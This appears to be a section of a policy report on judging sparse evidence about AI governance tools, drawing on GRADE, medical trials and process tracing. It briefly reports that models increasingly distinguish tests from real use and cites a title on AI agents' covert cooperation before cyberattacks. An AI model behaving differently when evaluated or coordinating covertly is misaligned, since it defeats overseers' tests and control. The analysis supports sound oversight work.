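# How AI safety policy should weigh sparse, low-quality evidence on what works

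## What is known about whether AI governance tools work

AI governance tools are rules, practices and institutions meant to reduce harm from artificial intelligence, such as a requirement that companies audit their systems or a public database of AI accidents. Governments have adopted many such tools since 2023 and now have to decide which ones to keep, extend or make compulsory, mostly without knowing whether they work. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found only limited evidence on how well current practices reduce risk in the real world. Their review drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations.

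In this section, a tool "works" to the extent that it reduces harm compared with what would have happened without it. This is hard to measure mainly because nobody can observe the outcome if the government had chosen differently.

Six tools come up often. Evaluations test what a model can do, for instance whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon. Audits formally review a system, or the company behind it, against a standard. Company safety frameworks state which dangerous capabilities a developer will look for and what it will do if it finds them. Incident reporting collects cases in which AI has caused harm. Licensing requires a developer to get official permission before it builds or releases certain systems. Compute thresholds determine which models a rule covers, based on the amount of computation used to train them. California's 2025 law on frontier models, the most capable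 ones, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

Few governments have made these tools compulsory for the companies that build the models. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) reviewed the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the European Union as one. Only 22 percent of the provisions they found are in binding law, and no jurisdiction in the sample except the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. Experience with AI governance therefore comes largely from voluntary or advisory measures, and a tool that achieves little when it is voluntary might achieve more if the law required it.

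### Four questions that people run together

"Does this tool work?" can mean at least four different things:

1. **Risk.** Does the danger exist, and how large is it?
2. **Compliance.** Do firms do what the tool asks of them?
3. **Behaviour.** Do firms act differently because of the tool?
4. **Harm.** Does the difference in their behaviour reduce harm?

Whether a danger is real, whether a remedy works, whether firms comply with a rule and whether the rule changes their behaviour are separate questions, and answering yes to one doesn't settle the others. A danger can be real even if the proposed remedy is useless. A firm can comply fully with a rule that requires only what it was already doing. It can also change its behaviour a great deal, at great expense, without making anyone safer.

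At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI developers promised to publish safety frameworks, and in 2025 twelve companies published or updated one. This count shows only that companies published documents they had promised to publish, but it is easily mistaken for evidence that the industry is getting its risks under control. Bengio and colleagues found few outside assessments of whether companies follow their frameworks, because most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce and no standard external audit exists. They also cite a study which found that AI companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

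The evidence on behaviour is better. According to the second update to the International AI Safety Report (2025), three leading developers put extra safeguards on new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone create biological weapons. Safeguards take money and effort, so adding them is stronger evidence than publishing a document. It still does not show that the frameworks caused the change, because the companies might have added the same safeguards out of fear of lawsuits or bad press, or because their staff were worried.

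Almost no research has tested whether the safeguards reduce harm. That would require knowing how many would-be attackers they stopped, and how many of those would otherwise have managed to obtain and handle the materials. Bengio and colleagues consider it hard to assess how much these material barriers still hold attackers back. Anyone who cites the twelve frameworks as proof of safety is assuming that compliance reduces harm, without evidence for the steps in between.

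A system prompt is a set of plain-language instructions that a company gives a chatbot before users type anything. Both a US executive order on AI in the federal government and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treat system prompts as something officials can usefully inspect. In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) reviewed 287 papers on system prompts and found that researchers contradict one another about what the prompts achieve. Some studies report fewer unsafe outputs when a prompt explicitly states the desired values, while others report that models stay unsafe despite explicit safety directives. An inspector who finds the right words in a prompt has confirmed compliance but may know very little about what the chatbot will do, and Neumann and colleagues warn of a "false sense of control".

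The gap exists in the public sector too. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of AI rules that bind government agencies, points out that an agency can fulfil every internal duty while the person affected never learns that AI contributed to the decision.

### What it would take to show an effect

The behaviour and harm questions are both about cause and effect, and researchers have a few standard ways of approaching those.

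In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose who gets the intervention. Suppose a regulator plans to audit two hundred firms but has staff for only a hundred this year. If it picks the first hundred at random, the two groups should be alike on average except for the audit, so a later difference in harm between them would be evidence that the audits caused it.

In an observational study, researchers compare groups that formed without their intervention, such as firms that chose to have an audit and firms that did not. These comparisons can be misleading because of confounding, which occurs when some other factor affects both who gets the tool and how things turn out. For example, suppose that audits have no effect on incidents, and that fifty careful firms have two incidents a year each while fifty careless firms have ten. If forty of the careful firms and ten of the careless ones volunteer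 for an audit, the audited firms will average 3.6 incidents and the unaudited firms 8.4. Audits will then appear to cut incidents by more than half, even though they made no difference. Confounding can also make audits appear to cause accidents, if the regulator audits the most dangerous firms first.

A case study closely examines a single instance, such as a company, law or accident. It can show how a tool operated and where it failed, but it usually has no comparison group to show what would have happened without the tool.

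Any of these studies may produce a sound result that does not hold elsewhere, which researchers call the problem of external validity. Even a flawless trial of audits on hiring software would not show whether audits catch dangerous capabilities in frontier models, where the auditors, methods and harms are all different.

### What the main assessments found

Bengio and colleagues organise their report around what they call the evidence dilemma. AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks and remedies arrives slowly. A government that acts early may entrench a useless or even harmful measure, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to harm. These two risks are hard to compare, and researchers disagree sharply about how much evidence a government should demand before it acts.

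Waiting can produce evidence about AI risks, because people misuse released models and somebody may notice, but it produces much less evidence about governance tools. If no government tries licensing, researchers still won't know in ten years how it affects AI developers.

Bengio and colleagues say a lack of incident reporting and monitoring makes it hard to assess how well AI governance tools work. Analysts need regular counts of harm to compare the periods before and after a tool is adopted. They also need monitoring to know which firms used the tool consistently, because a disappointing result could mean either that the tool is weak or that firms hardly applied it. The report covers evidence published before December 2025, and Bengio and colleagues consider it too early to assess in detail how the newest laws in the EU, South Korea and California will affect company practice or actual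 risk.

Almost nobody has run good studies of whether audits reduce harm. If several such studies had found no reduction, that would be evidence against audits, but a lack of studies is very weak evidence either way. "Limited evidence" therefore does not mean that the tools were tried and failed.

The evidence is somewhat better for technical safeguards. Researchers can attack a content filter thousands of times in a laboratory and record how often it fails, but they can't test a licensing regime this way. Bengio and colleagues report that the success rate of such attacks has been falling but remains relatively high. Even for filters, the results are better evidence of performance in tests than of performance across the range of ordinary use.

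Later assessments have reached similar conclusions. In a preliminary report published in July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, describes the same dilemma and observes that the dozens of governance instruments now in use "rarely measure real-world effectiveness". The panel plans separate briefs on several subjects, including the evaluation of governance instruments.

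Research from 2026 mostly works around the lack of data on whether governance tools reduce harm. Schwab and colleagues recorded which duties exist and how binding they are, which is useful groundwork but cannot show what the duties achieve. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) is more ambitious. It uses language models to simulate how far various policies would mitigate harm, adds experts' estimates of what each policy would cost and ordinary people's views on what they want enacted, and then searches for the combination that scores best. This could help a ministry shortlist policies. But the harm reduction is simulated and perceived, so errors in the simulations and in participants' beliefs about how policies work carry over into the results. Studies that measured harm with and without an AI governance tool are very hard to find, and even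 the well-known field research on New York City's hiring-audit law dealt mainly with compliance.

### Why the evidence is thin

Evidence is scarce partly because the field is new, which will change with time, but much of the scarcity comes from features of the industry that will still be there in ten years.

Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so only a small number of companies do it. With so few companies, a trial of a governance tool can detect only very large effects. Suppose a government randomly gave a new tool to six of the twelve companies with published frameworks, and four of the other six then had a serious incident while none of the six with the tool did. If the tool did nothing and four of the twelve companies were going to have an incident anyway, all four would still fall in the same group by chance about 6 percent of the time. The result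 would narrowly miss the 5 percent standard that many scientific fields use.

**Researchers often have no control group.** Companies sell the same model around the world, so a rule in one place may change the product everywhere. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about how far this goes. One view is that the safety measures in the EU's code apply to the model itself, and because building a separate model for each market is costly, the code becomes a global baseline for the companies that sign it. The other is that a company can keep one model and vary only the paperwork by country. Both may be right about different rules. If so, researchers could learn about documentation duties by comparing countries, but they would have no unaffected country to compare with when a rule changes the model.

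**The worst outcomes are rare.** Catastrophes will usually not happen whether or not a tool meant to prevent them is in place, so their absence is weak evidence that the tool works. If fifty models are released and none causes a disaster, the risk per release could still be nearly 6 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Data on near misses would help, because near misses happen more often than disasters and share some of their causes. But neither California's law nor the EU's requires companies to report them, according to research that Schwab and colleagues discuss.

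Common harms are easier to count, but the counts are hard to interpret. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55 percent. AI may have become more dangerous, more people may have used it, or journalists may have paid more attention. A new incident-reporting law would also raise the count if it worked, and the increase could be mistaken for evidence that the law had failed.

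Researchers who cannot observe harm often rely on test scores instead, which can be a poor substitute. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of the more reliable models.

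**Companies hold most of the data.** Developers know what went wrong during training and how their internal tests came out, and they have commercial reasons to keep much of it to themselves. Giving outsiders close access does not fully solve this. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic, a leading developer. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but outside researchers still have to take the conclusions largely on trust.

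Governments also withhold information. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July 2026 only after a limited preview, which the US government had requested so that it could assess the model's capabilities. This is unusually direct evidence on whether governance tools change companies' behaviour, since OpenAI changed its release at a government's request. It is much harder for outsiders to study whether such assessments reduce harm. The White House has since announced a framework for evaluating frontier models but is not releasing it publicly (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*).

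### How quickly findings go out of date

The remaining cause of thin evidence is the speed of AI progress. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that models' time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, most of which involve software. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that it completes 50% of the time.

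If the length of tasks that the best models can manage keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will double about 6.7 times during a two-year study of a governance tool, roughly a hundredfold increase. A study that begins when the best models manage one-hour tasks would end when they manage tasks of about a hundred hours, or two and a half working weeks. A further year for analysis and publication would bring the total to ten doublings, or about a thousandfold. At one doubling every seven months, the slow end of the range that the UN panel cites, the two-year increase would still be about elevenfold.

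Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no proper scale like temperature's, where each added degree means the same amount of extra heat. A longer time horizon shows that one model is better than another, but not how many times better. It therefore cannot show that AI becomes a hundred times more capable in two years, let alone a hundred times more dangerous. Progress is also uneven across kinds of work. In the same round of METR's research, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

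A finding about institutions does not go out of date as fast as AI models improve. How long it holds depends on what produced the result. Suppose a study finds that companies file their audits late when nobody fines them for it. That result comes from deadlines, penalties and managers' priorities, which change more slowly than models do, so it could easily hold for several generations of models.

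A finding that pre-release tests catch dangerous behaviour is far more fragile, because it depends on how models respond to tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a favourable result from a few years ago may no longer hold. Findings about compute thresholds can also become outdated. A study might have shown that a threshold captured all the most dangerous models of its year. But developers have since learned to improve performance by using more computation when a model answers a question, and a threshold that counts only training compute would miss that.

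Many findings depend both on how people and workplaces behave and on how AI is used. For example, a study of incident reporting might find that staff report most serious failures within a week. That result depends on staff being there to see the failures, which becomes less likely as companies hand longer tasks to AI agents that work with little supervision.

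## Evidence hierarchies and their critics

An evidence hierarchy ranks study designs by how much trust their results deserve. *‘Good’ evidence for improved policy making* (Abeysinghe and Parkhurst, 2013) gives a typical one, which runs from reviews that pool several randomised trials, through single trials and observational comparisons, down to case studies and expert opinion. Most evidence on AI governance tools comes from the bottom of that list, so if the ranking is right, policymakers should put very little trust in that evidence.

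Doctors began drawing up evidence hierarchies in the late 1970s because studies of the same treatment often disagreed, and because many treatments that experienced doctors had been sure of turned out to be useless or harmful.

### Two results that made the case for trials

Hormone replacement therapy supplies hormones that women's bodies stop making at menopause. It relieves hot flashes, and by the 1990s many doctors believed, on what looked like good evidence, that it also protected the heart. A 1998 analysis pooled the observational studies and found a 34 percent lower risk of coronary heart disease among women who took the combined form of the therapy, as Suissa (2012) recounts in *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*.

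The Women's Health Initiative, a US research programme, then randomly gave 16,608 women either the combined pill or a placebo. Its monitoring board stopped the trial early, after an average of 5.2 years. According to the main report, *Risks and benefits of estrogen plus progestin in healthy postmenopausal women* (2002), the rate of coronary heart disease was 29 percent higher in the hormone group, with a 95 percent confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects that fit the data) from 2 to 63 percent higher. Each year, for every 10,000 women, the hormone group had seven more cases of coronary heart disease, eight more strokes and eight more breast cancers, but six fewer bowel cancers and five fewer hip fractures. The risk to any one woman was small, but Americans had filled 31.7 million prescriptions for these drugs in 1992 alone.

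Confounding is one possible explanation, since women who chose hormones may have been healthier to begin with. Suissa instead blames immortal time bias, in which researchers count time before a treatment started as time on the treatment. In one study of women after heart surgery, 50 of the 92 "users" had started hormones only during the follow-up. A woman who had surgery in 1972 and started hormones in 1982 counted as a user for those ten years, although she had to survive them to become a user. The study reported 62 percent lower mortality among users. Researchers studying AI could easily make the same mistake by comparing firms that have completed three annual audits with firms that have not. They would be crediting the audits with three years of survival that a firm needed in order to complete them.

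Trials have also exposed harmful social programmes. Scared Straight took teenagers who had been in trouble, or seemed likely to be, into prisons where inmates gave frightening accounts of life inside. The documentary that made it famous in the late 1970s reported that nearly all the teenagers it followed stayed out of trouble for months afterwards, but it had no comparison group to show how similar teenagers did without the programme. *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues, 2013) reviewed nine US experiments with 946 young people and concluded that such programmes do more harm than doing nothing. In the Cochrane Library's version of the review, Petrosino and colleagues left out one trial with poor randomisation and another that had lost many participants. The odds of offending were still 1.68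 times as high among those who went through the programme (95 percent confidence interval 1.10 to 2.58). If 30 in every 100 teenagers would have offended without the programme, about 42 in every 100 would offend after it.

### How GRADE rates evidence

Early hierarchies ranked studies by design alone. GRADE, which health researchers began developing in 2000, starts from the design but lets other considerations move the rating. More than 120 organisations endorse or use it, according to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*

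Raters first fix the question: which people, which intervention, compared with what, and which outcome. They rate each outcome separately, because the same trials can be good evidence about deaths and poor evidence about quality of life. Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues (2013), in *GRADE Handbook*, set out the steps from there:

1. **Choose the starting level.** Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. Case series, in which everybody received the treatment, usually drop to very low because they have no comparison group. Expert opinion has no level of its own, and raters look instead for the evidence behind it.
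2. **Rate down.** Raters can take off one or two levels for each of five problems. These are risk of bias (flaws in how researchers ran the studies), inconsistency (unexplained disagreement between results), indirectness (the studies covered different people, interventions or outcomes from the ones in question), imprecision (too little data to pin the effect down) and publication bias (unwelcome results may have stayed in a drawer).
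3. **Rate up.** Raters can add one or two levels for a very large effect. They can add one if bigger doses go with bigger effects, and one if the likely remaining biases would have hidden the effect and not created it.
4. **State the final level.** High means that raters are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate. Moderate means that it is probably close but could be substantially different. Low means that it may well be substantially different, and very low means that it probably is.

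Schünemann and colleagues accept that two careful raters can reach different answers, and say the system's merit is that it makes people show their judgements.

Raters using GRADE no longer have to start observational studies at low certainty. Those who use ROBINS-I, a newer tool for assessing bias in non-randomised studies, already mark studies down for confounding, so a low start would count the same fault twice. The eighteenth paper in the series *GRADE Guidelines* explains that the tool puts randomised and non-randomised studies on a common scale for bias. Raters who use it start non-randomised studies at high certainty. *Effectiveness of outpatient financing reform from health savings accounts to pooling scheme*, a 2026 review of a Chinese health-insurance reform, did so.

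This usually changes how a rating is reached more than the rating itself. In *GRADE guidance 24 optimizing the integration of randomized and non-randomized studies*, Cuello-Garcia, Santesso and colleagues (2022) rate the evidence on whether vitamin D in pregnancy prevents wheezing in children. Six observational studies with about 35,000 participants lost two levels for likely confounding and selection bias, and a trial with 158 participants lost two levels for imprecision, so both ended at low certainty. In *Core GRADE 4*, part of a simplified version of the system, Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025) still start observational studies at low certainty and expect the two methods to reach the same rating.

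### Rating the case for incident reporting

To test whether a legal duty to report serious AI incidents leads to less harm than voluntary reporting, a study would have to measure harm to people, for which the number of reports is only a proxy. No published study seems to have made this comparison. The evidence consists of uncontrolled counts of AI incidents, experience with reporting schemes in fields such as aviation and medicine, and experts' reasoning about why reporting should help.

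| GRADE step | Judgement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | Low | There are no trials, and most of the evidence has no comparison group. |
| Risk of bias | Very serious | The duty makes people look harder for incidents, so it changes the count as well as, perhaps, the harm. |
| Inconsistency | Cannot judge | There are no estimates of the effect to compare. |
| Indirectness | Very serious | Airlines and hospitals differ from AI developers, and reports are easier to count than harm. |
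| Imprecision | Serious | With about a dozen leading developers, any estimate would have a very wide range. |
| Publication bias | Suspected | Companies hold the data and choose what to release. |
| Large effect | No upgrade | Nobody has measured one. |
| Dose and response | No upgrade | Nobody has shown that stricter duties go with less harm. |
| Biases that would hide the effect | No upgrade yet | This would need a fall in recorded harm. |
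| Final level | Very low | |

Bias alone gives the evidence the lowest rating, so the remaining problems cannot lower it further. Schünemann and colleagues list closer surveillance of one group among the standard flaws of observational studies, and a reporting duty brings closer surveillance by design. But the same bias could one day strengthen the evidence for the duty. If recorded harm fell after a government introduced the duty, even though the duty made harm easier to record, the bias would have understated the fall. Raters could then add a level if the study were otherwise sound.

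### What randomisation guarantees

The philosopher John Worrall attacked the usual reason for putting trials at the top. His argument, in *What Evidence in Evidence-Based Medicine?* (2002), and later papers, runs roughly like this:

1. People treat trials as special because random assignment balances every other factor that affects the outcome, including factors that nobody has thought of.
2. Any single random split can leave the groups unbalanced on some factor, and there is no limit to the factors that might matter, so some imbalance is likely.
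3. Researchers can balance the known factors on purpose, without randomising.
4. Randomisation therefore does not guarantee what its defenders say it does, and a careful observational study can be just as trustworthy.

The second premise is right. If each of twenty independent factors had a 5 percent chance of being seriously imbalanced, at least one would be seriously imbalanced 64 percent of the time.

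Some evidence also supports Worrall's conclusion. Several large observational studies reported that inhaled steroids cut deaths among people with chronic lung disease by 30 to 40 percent. Suissa reworked one of them with rounded figures. The original method gave 11.1 deaths per 100 person-years among users and 15.6 among non-users, but it included 1,500 person-years from before users' first prescriptions in the users' total. When Suissa moved those years to the non-users' total, both rates came to 13.3. A randomised trial of 6,112 patients also found that the steroids made no difference to mortality. The observational data could therefore give the right answer if analysed properly.

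Statisticians reply that a trial doesn't need balance on every factor, because random assignment lets researchers fairly estimate how far all the imbalances together could shift the result. The interval in the hormone trial, from 2 to 63 percent, already allows for an unlucky split. The pooled observational studies of the combined therapy also had an interval, from 16 to 47 percent lower risk, but it allowed only for chance and not for bias, which was the real error.

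This reply is convincing for a trial with 8,000 women in each group, but much less so for a trial of twelve AI developers. If four of the twelve are careless, a random split into two groups of six would put two careless companies in each group only about 45 percent of the time. A regulator would do better to pair similar companies and toss a coin within each pair, which combines randomisation with the deliberate matching that Worrall recommends.

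### From "it worked there" to "it will work here"

Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher of science, grants that a well-run trial can show that a treatment worked for the people who took part. But she and the economist Angus Deaton argue in *Understanding and Misunderstanding Randomized Controlled Trials* (2018) that the result may not hold elsewhere, because a trial gives the average effect in one group at one place and time. Whether the treatment works in another place depends on conditions there, which Cartwright calls support factors, and randomisation provides no information about those. Anyone who argues from "it worked there" to "it will work here" must therefore also assume that the conditions are alike in the ways that matter, and the conclusion is no more secure than that assumption, however good the trial was.

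Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. A rule that made careful firms safer but pushed careless ones into secrecy might show no overall effect.

The hormone trial later became an example of Cartwright's point. Its participants were 63 on average, more than a decade past the usual age of menopause, but US regulators put severe warnings on the drugs for everyone. In November 2025 the US health department, HHS, announced that regulators would start removing most of the warnings. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk*, a 2026 review, describes later analyses in which women closer to menopause seemed to face different risks. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán and colleagues had also re-analysed observational data to mimic the trial. According to a summary in *Probing the Pre-diagnostic Phase of Parkinson's Disease in Population-Based Studies*, they found that time since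 menopause and length of follow-up explained most of the gap between the two kinds of study. This explanation differs from Suissa's, and both may be partly right.

None of this supports the old belief that hormones protect the heart. Officials spoke of cutting cardiovascular risk by as much as half, but Nanette Santoro, a lead researcher with the Women's Health Initiative, said the evidence doesn't really support such benefits, according to Scientific American's *FDA Strips Health Risk Warnings from Menopause Hormone Therapy*.

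Defenders of trials can reply that observational studies are also done in particular settings. Someone who relies on one instead of a trial still has to assume that the result will hold elsewhere, and starts with a less reliable result. GRADE also already covers this problem under "indirectness". The reply seems right, and it means that Cartwright's argument is a reason to trust a trial less if it was done in a very different setting, or if it is old and the field changes as fast as AI, but not a reason to trust weak designs more.

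### Should anyone rank designs at all?

In *Down with the Hierarchies* (2014), the philosopher of medicine Jacob Stegenga rejects even the most sophisticated evidence hierarchies. How well a study supports a claim depends on its size, execution, analysis and relevance as well as its design, and no single ranking captures all of these. A small, badly run trial can be worse evidence than a large, careful observational study. A hierarchy that ignores this will sometimes rank the weaker evidence higher, but if other features can override design, the ranking no longer seems to serve any purpose.

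The people who run these systems concede some of the difficulty. Guyatt and colleagues describe three reviews that used different thresholds for labelling a study high risk (one, two or three failed checklist items), and they admit that nobody may ever know which threshold is right.

A default ranking is still useful when raters can override it, because anyone who wants to depart from it has to justify doing so. A company that wants an uncontrolled count of incidents to pass for strong evidence has to give a reason, which other people can check. Stegenga's later book, *Medical Nihilism* (2018), argues that trials and pooled reviews are themselves so easy to manipulate that people should have little confidence in most medical treatments, so he is not asking for leniency either.

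Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argue in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007) that establishing a cause normally takes both evidence that it makes a difference to the outcome and evidence of a mechanism by which it does so. They object that hierarchies ranking only comparisons between groups leave out the second kind. Evidence of a mechanism helps rule out confounding as the explanation for a difference between groups, and comparing groups helps show whether a mechanism has a net effect or another mechanism cancels it. *What counts as good evidence?* (Nutley, Powell and Davies, 2013) reports a similar proposal from medical researchers who want GRADE to consider whether a finding makes biological sense.

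The obvious reply is that plausible mechanisms are easy to come up with. Hormone therapy was expected to protect the heart because it lowers "bad" cholesterol, and prison visits were expected to deter crime because prison is frightening. Both predictions were wrong. Suissa describes how mistaken findings about a drug prompt animal research into how it might work, which then makes the findings look better supported. A treatment can also work without a known mechanism, and doctors were right to use aspirin for some seventy years before anyone could explain it.

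Russo and Williamson can answer that they want evidence for each link, not just a plausible explanation. Incident reporting works only if staff notice failures and report them, someone analyses the reports, and developers change something as a result. Researchers can check each of these links without a trial. Finding that nobody read the reports would count heavily against the tool, but GRADE has no obvious place to record it.

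### Evidence that fits the question

Hierarchies rank evidence about whether an intervention works, and Abeysinghe and Parkhurst object mainly to using them for other questions. Governments also have to decide whether a policy is affordable, fair, lawful and acceptable, and they can seldom find that out from a trial. For instance, a health ministry that wants to prevent diabetes needs to know who gets it and why, which it cannot learn from trials of treatments. Abeysinghe and Parkhurst propose that policymakers first state the criteria for the decision, then choose the kind of evidence appropriate to each, and only then judge the quality of that evidence by the standards of the field that produced it.

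For incident reporting, this would mean interviews about whether engineers fear punishment for reporting, legal analysis of whether reports can stay confidential, and cost data from companies. All of this evidence could be excellent even while the evidence on harm remains very low in quality.

Cost, legality and public support are easier to establish than whether a policy reduces harm, and good evidence on them can make a policy look well founded when nobody knows its effect. Deciding which evidence is "appropriate" is also a judgement, and Nutley and colleagues point out that some people have more power than others to decide what counts as good evidence. The approach is sound as long as the question about effect is assessed separately and held to its own strict standard.

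### Wishful thinking

A defender of hierarchies could accept all of these criticisms and still want to keep one, because without it people can more easily find the results they want. Those who design, fund or vote for a policy usually want it to have worked. In a properly run trial, they must decide in advance which outcome to measure, assign the groups at random, and accept the result. In an uncontrolled study, they can choose which firms to compare, over which period, and which harms to count. Even people who try several versions in good faith tend to stop at the one that looks right to them.

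Bias can persist even when researchers try to avoid it and many studies agree. One of the flawed lung studies was described in its title as free of immortal time bias, but Suissa found that bias in it. The hormone studies largely agreed with one another, but many shared the same kind of flaw. The incentives for bias are at least as strong in AI, since developers produce much of the evidence about their own safeguards. Guyatt and colleagues treat a collection of small, industry-funded studies as a warning sign in medicine, and there is no reason to trust such evidence more in AI.

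A weak design does not mean that a study's result is probably wrong. *Concordance of Results from Randomized and Observational Analyses within the Same Study* cites reviews in which observational studies and trials generally agreed, although their odds ratios differed by more than half in 62 percent of cases. *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, from October 2026, attributes many of the well-known disagreements to avoidable design flaws, such as starting follow-up at the wrong time. The critics are therefore right that readers should look for specific flaws and not judge a study only by its type of design. But the burden of proof should stay with whoever says that a policy works.

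### When almost everything rates "very low"

Audits, licensing, safety frameworks and compute thresholds would probably all get the same grade as incident reporting, so the grades would not help anyone choose between them.

An evidence hierarchy still has some use as a check on what people claim. For example, a minister would be wrong to call audits either proven or useless.

The reasons for a grade are more informative than the grade itself. Suppose two tools both rate very low, one because its evidence from AI developers has no comparison group, and the other because its evidence comes from well-run studies of airlines. The first needs a study with a comparison group, while the second needs a check on whether AI companies resemble airlines in the ways that matter. A policymaker who sees only the grade would miss this difference, so anyone rating AI policies should publish the whole table.

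Evidence can also earn a higher grade when the question is more modest. The GRADE Working Group now defines certainty as confidence that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a range. Nobody could defend an estimate that pre-release testing cuts harm by 20 percent, but the claim that it cuts harm at all is easier to defend. Raters should still scrutinize that claim, since the people behind Scared Straight would have said the same about their program. A low grade also doesn't by itself determine what to recommend. Guideline writers sometimes make strong recommendations on weak evidence, and *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) allows this as an exception.

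### What could have a trial

The evidence on some AI questions rates very low only because nobody has run the studies. A video platform could show a "made with AI" label to a random half of its users and compare how many in each half believe or share a false clip. With millions of users, even a small effect would show up.

Procedures for reviewing AI systems are almost as easy to test. A regulator could plant known flaws in a set of safety reports, give a checklist to a randomly chosen half of the reviewers, and count the flaws each group finds. Each group would need to make roughly 400 independent attempts to find a flaw for the regulator to detect, with reasonable reliability, an increase from 50 to 60 percent in the share found. The result would still be indirect evidence about harm, since finding a flaw helps only if someone fixes it.

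Licensing is harder to randomise, because legislatures are unlikely to decide by lottery which companies need a licence. An agency could still randomise parts of the process, such as which applications get a second reviewer.

An international treaty on AI cannot be tested in a trial. Countries choose whether to join, and those that join will differ from those that don't. If the treaty works, it will also protect countries outside it, so a comparison between members and non-members would miss much of the benefit. A low evidence rating for a treaty therefore mostly reflects the impossibility of a trial, whereas the same rating for a label means that someone has neglected a cheap experiment. Abeysinghe and Parkhurst warn that a preference for trials can draw attention away from structural causes and towards single measures that are easy to test. A government that demanded trial evidence for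 everything would adopt labels and checklists but never a treaty, even if the treaty would do far more good.

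## What case studies can show

Governments will never be able to run trials of many AI governance tools, so they often have to rely on case studies. GRADE would rate nearly all of these as very low-quality evidence, but some should still change a reader's mind much more than others. A simple rule of probability helps to identify which ones.

### How far a case should move a belief

Suppose a minister thinks there is a 30 percent chance that audits reduce harm. Bayes' rule gives the revised probability once new evidence comes in. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.30 means odds of 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. The rule is then:

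odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 changes nothing, a ratio above 1 supports the claim, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. Dividing the new odds by one plus the new odds converts them back to a probability.

Evidence that fits a claim gives it only weak support if that evidence would be almost as likely were the claim false. For example, suppose a company introduces audits and then has a year without incidents. Suppose also that 90 percent of such companies would have a quiet year if audits work, and 85 percent would if they don't. The likelihood ratio is then 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06, and the minister's belief that audits work should rise from 30 percent to 31 percent.

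These probabilities are usually guesses, so the result is only as reliable as the guesses. Writing them down is still useful because it forces people to ask how likely the same evidence would be if they were wrong.

### Four tests for a single case

Process tracing is a method from political science for testing a causal claim within one case. Researchers work out which traces the claim predicts, such as documents, dates or statements, and which traces rival explanations predict, and then go and look for them. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, describes four tests of differing strength:

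- **Straw in the wind.** Finding the trace makes the claim a little more plausible, and not finding it makes the claim a little less plausible.
- **Hoop.** The claim has to pass this test to stay in the running, but passing doesn't confirm it.
- **Smoking gun.** Finding the trace strongly supports the claim, but not finding it does little damage.
- **Doubly decisive.** Finding the trace confirms the claim and eliminates its rivals, and not finding it sinks the claim.

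Suppose researchers want to know whether an audit caused a company to fix a fault in its software, and they start out 30 percent confident that it did. They could check whether the audit report mentions the fault. If the audit caused the repair, the report almost certainly mentions the fault, but the auditor might have raised it only in conversation, so say the probability is 95 percent. If the company made the repair for some other reason, the report might still mention the fault, say with a probability of 60 percent.

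If the report mentions the fault, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.60, or about 1.58, and the odds rise from 0.43 to 0.68, a probability of about 0.40. If the report does not mention it, the ratio is 0.05/0.40, or 0.125, and the probability drops to about 0.05. This is a hoop test, because failing it nearly rules the claim out while passing it makes the claim only modestly more likely.

The table gives illustrative figures for all four tests, each starting from a probability of 0.30.

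| Test | Chance of the trace if the claim is true | Chance of the trace if it is false | Belief if found | Belief if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Smoking gun | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.26 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

An email in which the chief engineer orders the repair "because of what the auditors found" would be strong evidence that the audit led to the repair. Most companies that act on an audit never write such an email or never let researchers see it, so not finding one is only weak evidence that the audit had no effect.

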